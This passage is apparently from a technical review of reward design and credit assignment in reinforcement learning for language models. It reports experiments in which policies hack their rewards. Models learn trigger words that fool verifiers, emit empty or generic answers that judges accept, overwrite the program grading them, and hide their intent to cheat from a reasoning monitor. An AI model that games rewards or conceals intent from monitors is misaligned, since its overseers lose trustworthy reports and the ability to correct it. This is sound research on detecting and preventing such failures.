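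5. It multiplies that reward's advantage at each token by 0.5 + 0.5 × q/(average q).

A token whose q is six times the average gets a weight of 3.5, and a token with a q of zero gets 0.5. These weights would change an advantage of −0.58 to −2.03 and −0.29, respectively. The weights average one, so each reward's total credit stays the same, but sound tokens still get at least half of the usual blame.

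The fairest baseline is GDPO, which scales each reward separately, as MRTPO does, but spreads it evenly over the response. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Task | Model size | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, average of six tests | 3 billion | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| | 7 billion | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Following instructions, average | 4 billion | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| | 7 billion | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
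| Calling tools, live tests | 1.5 billion | 64.8 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| | 3 billion | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.6 |

The gains over GDPO are small, and some are within the variation between training runs. An ablation on the larger SQL model gives better evidence that the placement of credit matters. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the same weights among the tokens, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. Finer placement made a bigger difference to how fast models learned from rewards that depend on a few tokens. After ten training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the required tool-calling format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO.

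MRTPO makes each training step take 10–20% longer. It also needs a reward whose basis can be written down, and a person's unexplained preference for one answer doesn't provide that basis. In these experiments, programs checked all the rewards.

### When the policy exploits the step scores

PRMs need neither sampling during training nor a written basis for each reward, but a policy can learn to score higher on them without reasoning better. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with a Skywork PRM of the same size as the only source of reward. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

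To find out what the PRM was rewarding, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to problems from the following year without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the model's PRM score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The other 57% remained, but accuracy stayed so low that little of it can have been a reward for correct solutions.

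The experiment is a harsh test because the model could solve almost none of the problems, which left it few legitimate ways to earn more reward. The 43% also applies to only one small PRM, but a larger one did no better. With Qwen's seven-billion-parameter PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. This PRM detects errors, and the reward was its lowest step score, so a response that made no claims received the maximum reward.

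Testing a PRM on ordinary solutions would not have predicted either failure. Before any training, rephrasing had changed the scores of two seven-billion-parameter PRMs by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Qwen's PRM also resisted a direct attack, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. On new problems, the tokens raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 but lowered the Qwen model's from 0.29 to 0.25. *EST-PRM* (2026) found more weaknesses by testing other edits that leave correctness unchanged. Of five public PRMs, Math-Shepherd and Skywork's were most sensitive to position, while Qwen's and DeepSeek's were most sensitive to inflating the number of steps.

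*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared verifier rewards with the product of a PRM's step scores. With the product as the reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.1% under ordinary GRPO. The seven-billion-parameter model did almost as well with the product (92.0%) as under ordinary GRPO (92.3%). It was much stronger before training, so it probably had more ways to earn the reward through correct reasoning.

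### Taking the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues blame much of this exploitation on adding up step scores, and propose using the lowest score instead. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. If a failed response begins with two steps that only restate the problem and plan a solution, and the worst step comes later, those two steps also get the worst step's score.

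| Step | PRM score | Credit from adding later scores | Credit from PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Plans a solution | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Makes an error | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Builds on the error | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Adding the scores rewards the first step even though the response failed. The policy can then learn to think about problems without solving them, as Cheng and colleagues observed. PURE penalizes every step that led to the error. In practice, it uses a smooth version of the minimum score, which in this example puts about 95% of the weight on the worst step.

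Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, and accuracy on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30% by step 80. PURE remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at the best point of each run. In the last column, the model also received verifier rewards on a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Before training | Verifier only | PRM only | PRM with some verifier rewards |
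|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The PRM-based methods needed about 30% as many steps to match the verifier's accuracy. The largest gain, from 48.3% to 53.3%, comes almost entirely from one small test, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Without that test, the gain is 0.6 points. The other two models' gains are spread more evenly across the tests.

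Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed exploitation of the PRM but didn't prevent it. At about step 270, the model trained on the PRM alone began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. The minimum also leaves the incentive to exploit the PRM in place, because a response that stops after the two planning steps in the example scores 0.9, as much as a complete solution with no errors. In their main experiment, verifier rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure. When they doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training collapsed despite the verifier rewards, after the verifier accepted long, repetitive answers.

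### Using the scores only when every answer fails

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy is to use the PRM only when every answer in a group fails and GRPO therefore gets no learning signal from the verifier. After one pass through the MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were still all wrong on 39.9% of them. The table gives that model's accuracy in per cent with different uses of the PRM.

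| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| PRM product only | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| PRM product when all answers fail | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| PRM step scores only | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| PRM step scores when all answers fail (VeriGate) | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Most of the improvement came from restricting when the PRM applies, since even the crude product worked with that restriction. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for the larger one. In percentage points, the average gains across six tests are 3.0 and 1.6.

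VeriGate's step credit also has a flaw, because it can favor earlier steps over equally good later ones. VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, subtracts the group's average sum, and divides by the standard deviation of the sums. If every response in the group has three steps that each score 0.8, the sums are 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, and the credits are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all the sums by the same amount doesn't change the credits. But raising every step's score by the same amount raises the earlier sums more, so the proof doesn't rule out this form of exploitation.

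Math-Shepherd, a second PRM, also scored the responses of models trained with Qwen's PRM. It gave 0.14 to VeriGate's responses and 0.03 to those from training on the product, which suggests that VeriGate relied less on the quirks of Qwen's PRM. But both models solved fewer than 2% of these hard problems, so agreement between two PRMs is weak evidence of better reasoning. PURE and VeriGate have been tested only on mathematics, so neither shows how to stop a model from exploiting a reward that comes from human preferences.

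### Grading the reasoning text

Another objection applies even to accurate step scores. People and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do. If a grader rewards the reasoning for how it reads, training can make it look sound without changing the model's behaviour. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is to keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning text.

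This practice rules out using a PRM on that text, but finer credit doesn't always require grading it. VinePPO's verifier, for instance, needs to check only the final answer of each continuation. A Shapley division also avoids grading the text if the score depends only on the final answer, but not if the score comes from a reward model that takes the steps as input.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct reward for reasoning that merely looks good, but every outcome reward still affects the reasoning tokens that led to the answer. In Zhai and colleagues' SQL experiment, the three-billion-parameter model's responses were 40% shorter than under GDPO because reasoning that didn't affect the query received less credit. Hiding the reasoning also gives up the benefit Uesato and colleagues found in feedback on steps, because a grader given only the final answer can't penalize faulty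 steps that led to a correct one.

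## When the reward is wrong in a pattern or does not say what it is for

A policy can exploit errors in the verdict on a whole response, just as it can exploit errors in a process reward model's scores for single steps. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word, and the policy solves 20% of the problems whether or not it uses that word. An answer with the word always earns 1 and an answer without it earns 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common. More samples only make this difference clearer. If the verifier's errors were random, answers with the word would earn no more on average than answers without it.

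The verifier's error rate also changes as the policy learns. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word at first, the false-positive rate is 1% and Youden's J is 0.99. Once every answer contains the word, J is zero, although the verifier has not changed. A value of J measured before training therefore applies only to the untrained policy.

### A controlled test

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier and added one kind of error at a time. Training lasted 500 steps, always on new problems. The table gives accuracy after training, in per cent. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

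| Verifier's error | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
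| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, though more slowly than usual.

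Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50. Few groups then contained differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer halved the range of accepted errors but led to lower accuracy, probably because it taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

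The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different ways of answering. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly followed it with sound arithmetic. Models that learned to write "python" wrote code they couldn't run, then made up its output. The reward reinforced the made-up output along with the word.

### Which triggers a policy exploits

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that answers containing it would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose the model solves each problem 20% of the time. With GRPO's scaling, a correct answer gets an advantage of 2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 30% of answers with the trigger are correct, its conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 15% are correct, it is −0.125.

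They then tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, and concluded that the outcome depends mainly on the conditional advantage and on how often the phrase appears before training. Gupta and Joshi condense this into a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two. Egashira and colleagues give full figures for four phrases, so we can check the rule:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
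|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

Neither the product nor its absolute value ranks these outcomes, so the two factors are more useful separately. A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with correct answers, even if it is rare at first. Accuracy then levels off because the model can earn the reward by using the phrase without answering correctly. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear if it is rare, as the model learns to answer correctly. If it is common, training can reinforce it before correct answers become dominant. The model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without giving an answer.

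One instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, so the verifier never rewarded it for using the word, and the model learned as if the verifier were perfect.

The "python" trigger also lost its effect when the verifier accepted only half of the wrong answers that contained it. This is probably because a wrong answer with the word then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earned 1. At that rate, the word still helps a model that solves 20% of the problems, but becomes a disadvantage once the model's average reward exceeds 0.5. A wrong answer with the word would earn as much as a correct one only if the verifier always accepted it. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the lost effect to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the reason, because the conditional advantage is calculated from perfect verdicts and doesn't depend on how often the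 false positive occurs. When the verifier accepted 80% of the wrong answers with the word, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100 to a level below that of normal training.

Using a perfect verifier at some steps also helped. One step in ten was enough to keep accuracy from levelling off early, but preventing the "python" collapse required one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

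### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models used as judges have unintended errors that a policy can exploit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered one when a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The judge accepted generic opening phrases with no solution after them, even though it had the correct answer to compare with. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and Gupta and Joshi report that about 94% of them consisted of the same phrase. In another study they review, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

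Some systematic false positives are not exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a public set of programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors added 8.37 points to the training reward but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that they didn't become more common over 800 steps. An opening phrase that fools a judge works everywhere, but exploiting a gap in one problem's tests probably helps little on other problems.

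In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how long a policy takes to find such a flaw. They gave a model a bonus whenever its response had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when good responses already tended to have the feature. On instruction-following tasks, the odds of containing the favoured words were 1.09 times as high for good responses as for bad ones, and exploitation began at step 116. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478. Six runs are not many, but the order was the same on medical questions. On those questions, training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus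 raised it to 47.4.

Outside such experiments, nobody has a perfect verifier to compare with. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore uses a second, stronger judge from a different model family to grade the same responses every 20 steps. A constant gap between the judges' scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the judge used in training. This check fails if both judges have the same weakness, and Gupta and Joshi describe a policy whose responses also fooled the stronger judge.

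### What a preference was for

In all these cases, someone could say what the correct verdict was. But even a sincere human preference can leave unclear which qualities of an answer led to it, as with the two answers about South Africa's president.

Suppose a reward model scores answers by two features, with

score = w_C × C + w_L × L,

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and L is 1 if it is long. In every training pair, one answer is correct and long and the other is wrong and short. People choose the first 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of two points. The reward model therefore fits the data perfectly whenever w_C + w_L = 2. It could give both points to correctness, or both to length.

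Training splits the credit between correctness and length arbitrarily. If both weights start at zero, every update changes them equally, so each ends up at 1. A short correct answer and a long wrong one then get the same score, although people may have cared only about correctness. If L instead differs by 2 within each pair while correctness still differs by 1, w_L grows twice as fast and is multiplied by twice the difference, so length accounts for 1.6 of the two points. A large language model has far more features, but training can likewise give credit to those that vary most or are easiest to detect.

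Testing a reward model in the ordinary way, on new pairs of the same kind, won't reveal the problem because all these weights make the same predictions on those pairs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) calls this reward misidentification, where a learned reward has low test error but produces poor behaviour when a policy maximizes it. Such a policy can break the correlation in the data by writing long wrong answers.

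If we add pairs in which the correct answer is the short one, and people still choose the correct answer 88% of the time, then w_C − w_L must also be 2, so w_C is 2 and w_L is 0. With 900 of the original pairs and 100 of the new ones, the standard error of w_L is about 0.16. Without the new pairs, even a million comparisons would leave w_L undetermined. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) sets the general standard that infinite, exhaustive comparisons must determine a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Whether a real dataset meets this standard depends on which comparisons are missing.

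Length has been a problem in practice. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone could reproduce most of the improvement that RLHF had brought in their tests. Agreement with the user is a harder problem. The same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written response that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. If raters like agreement, collecting more comparisons will only measure that preference more accurately, and the designer will still have to decide whether to reward it.

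### Differences between annotators

Pooling annotators with different tastes hides another kind of ambiguity. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer longer answers by two points and 30% prefer shorter ones by two points. The longer answer wins about 65% of comparisons, so the reward model learns a mild preference of 0.63 points for length, which no annotator holds. A policy trained on this reward can learn to write long answers for everyone, including the 30% who dislike them.

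Comparisons of two answers may not even reveal that there are two groups. Take three answers, A, B and C, and two possible populations. In the first, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. People split 50–50 on every pair in both populations, but if they choose the best of all three, B wins a third of the time in the first population and never in the second.

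*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a model where one person's preferences for different answers can be correlated, pairwise comparisons can't identify the correlations but choices among three answers can. Recording which annotator made each choice would also help, as long as each person judges several related pairs.

### Improvement under meaningless rewards

Even a meaningless reward can improve a model's accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, according to the first version of the paper. Such rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo models.

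Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, PPO's limit on changes in probability. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Clipping could therefore strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit, reasoning by writing code without running it, grew from 65% of responses to more than 90%, and in this model it was associated with better answers. The "python" trigger encouraged a similar habit in Egashira's models, where it was severely harmful.

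Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping effect is too small for the model to learn anything useful from it. They find that clipping makes responses less varied, but that this isn't enough to improve accuracy. They also observe gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

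Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete the text of 54.6% of the 500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems instead. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random and incorrect ones produced small, unstable gains at best. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small gain on a cleaner test, but the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned the expected answer format.

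Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that neither clipping nor memorised problems can be the whole explanation. They took two versions of an OLMo 2 model, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from early in the next stage, which used more task-focused data. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, and tested them on newly generated problems. The table gives the results of 16 runs in each case.

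| Source of the responses | Version trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the quality of the responses can't explain the difference. But the average results are far below the best ones. Random rewards changed each run in a different way, and a few of those changes happened to be useful. Picking the best run by its test accuracy adds the information about correct answers that the reward lacked.

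Random rewards can raise average accuracy even without favouring correct answers, because accuracy has more room to rise than to fall when it starts low. If training is equally likely to raise or lower the logit of a correct answer by 3, an accuracy of 13.5% becomes either 76% or 0.8%, for an average of 38%. The effect reverses when accuracy starts above 50%, so it can explain only some of the reported gains.

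The random rewards seem to have strengthened a way of answering that the model already had. When Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, improved the Qwen model's MATH score by 19.4% over its default prompt. In a related criticism, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the same model with better prompting.

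The explanations are compatible, and the dispute is partly about how much each contributes in a particular model. Running the same training with random rewards gives a useful baseline for testing a reward, because only improvement beyond that baseline can be due to the information the reward provides about the answers.

### Changing what gets the credit

As the two-feature example suggests, the most direct remedy is to collect pairs that differ in one feature. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for their judge. They cut 20,000 responses down to the first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Since ordinary solutions often begin with the same kind of sentence, the judge had to learn that the opening alone doesn't make an answer correct. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, and the smaller one agreed with people about as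 well as the best judge without this training. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether a policy trained against these judges would learn new ways to get wrong answers accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that a similar method prevented all eight collapses when policies were trained, but that a new search still found tokens that fooled the improved judges 9–31% of the time. The method also works only for features that somebody has thought of.

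Another approach gives separate rewards for separate qualities. In 2024, Lichang Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with one output for length and another for everything else, then discarded the length output before training the policy. This can also discard deserved credit, since a complete answer is often longer. Checklists go further by scoring each requirement separately. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. However, a checklist leaves out whatever its author forgot. In one study of medical and scientific questions, a strong judge applied the checklist well, yet judges without the checklist preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge couldn't fix this because the problem was in what the checklist rewarded.

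We could also ask people why they preferred an answer. They can mark faulty spans, as Zeqiu Wu's annotators did, or rate each answer on several scales, such as correctness and verbosity, as in Nvidia's 2023 HelpSteer collection. We can sometimes learn as much from one comparison with a reason as from many without, but people don't always know their reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked, nearly all denied that its position had affected their choice. A rater swayed by an answer's length may likewise say they chose it for its accuracy.

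### Naming the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt and leaves the reward unchanged. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, consider training examples in which the code passes the given test but fails on all other inputs. During training, they add an instruction to write that kind of code. The instruction is absent when people use the model later. They hope the model learns to cheat only when told to, rather than in general.

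The eligibilities from earlier sections suggest why this could work. If the model would choose the cheating solution with probability 0.1, imitating that solution raises its logit by 0.9 times the step size. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the logit rises by only 0.1 times the step size, because the model has little left to learn. This fits Wichers and colleagues' advice to choose the instruction that, before training, best elicits the unwanted behaviour.

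They tested this only in supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, so an instruction that makes cheating more likely also puts more cheating in the training data. If the model cheats nine times as often and each instance has a ninth of the effect, the average effect on the model is unchanged. Any protection must then come from the model linking cheating to the instruction. Wichers and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by generating responses with the ordinary prompt and adding the instruction only when calculating the update.

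In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. The model still learned to exploit the reward, but this no longer led to misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites Wong and colleagues, who found that inoculation only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and Riché and Warncke, who found that part of the effect comes from using any fixed prompt during training.

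The model may also still show the unwanted behaviour under some prompts. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well by default, but telling them that they were evil easily brought the misbehaviour back. Just telling them that they wrote insecure code also brought it back to some extent.

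### Whether finer credit would help

Assigning credit to individual steps doesn't correct a systematic error in the reward, because the credit measures each step's effect on that same reward. Suppose a response has a 20% chance of being accepted until the policy writes a trigger word that guarantees acceptance. With exact credit, the word gets 0.8 and everything after it gets zero, so the policy can learn to use the trigger faster than under response-level credit.

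But finer credit could also limit the damage. Response-level credit would give 0.8 to every token, including any false arithmetic after the word, while exact values would give that arithmetic no credit. With exact values, the "python" models might have learned the word without learning to make up results, though nobody seems to have tried this. They still wouldn't have learned arithmetic from those answers, since correct steps after the word would get no credit either.

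If the designer knows where the error enters, withholding credit there can help. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studied training without an answer key, where the most common answer among the model's own responses counts as correct. A model can earn this reward by always giving the same answer. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in one such run fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. The final-answer tokens were a small part of each response but accounted for most of the collapse. Leaving them out of the update, so that only the reasoning received credit, kept training stable for ten passes through the data. Training with process reward models, which also assign credit to parts of a response, collapsed quickly in this setting.

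Another method reduces the credit of whole responses that look like exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that could overwrite the program that graded it. It did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied such shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of responses in which the pattern was strong. With this change, the model cheated in 24.9% of its attempts and solved 12.0% of the problems. The method worked because the pattern provided information that was missing from the reward.

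Dividing a preference score provides no such information. In the two-feature example, the reward model gives one point for correctness and one for length, so a perfect division would assign the length point to the sentences that make the answer longer. Someone inspecting the shares might notice that padding earns a reward, but the policy would keep receiving that reward until they changed the reward model.
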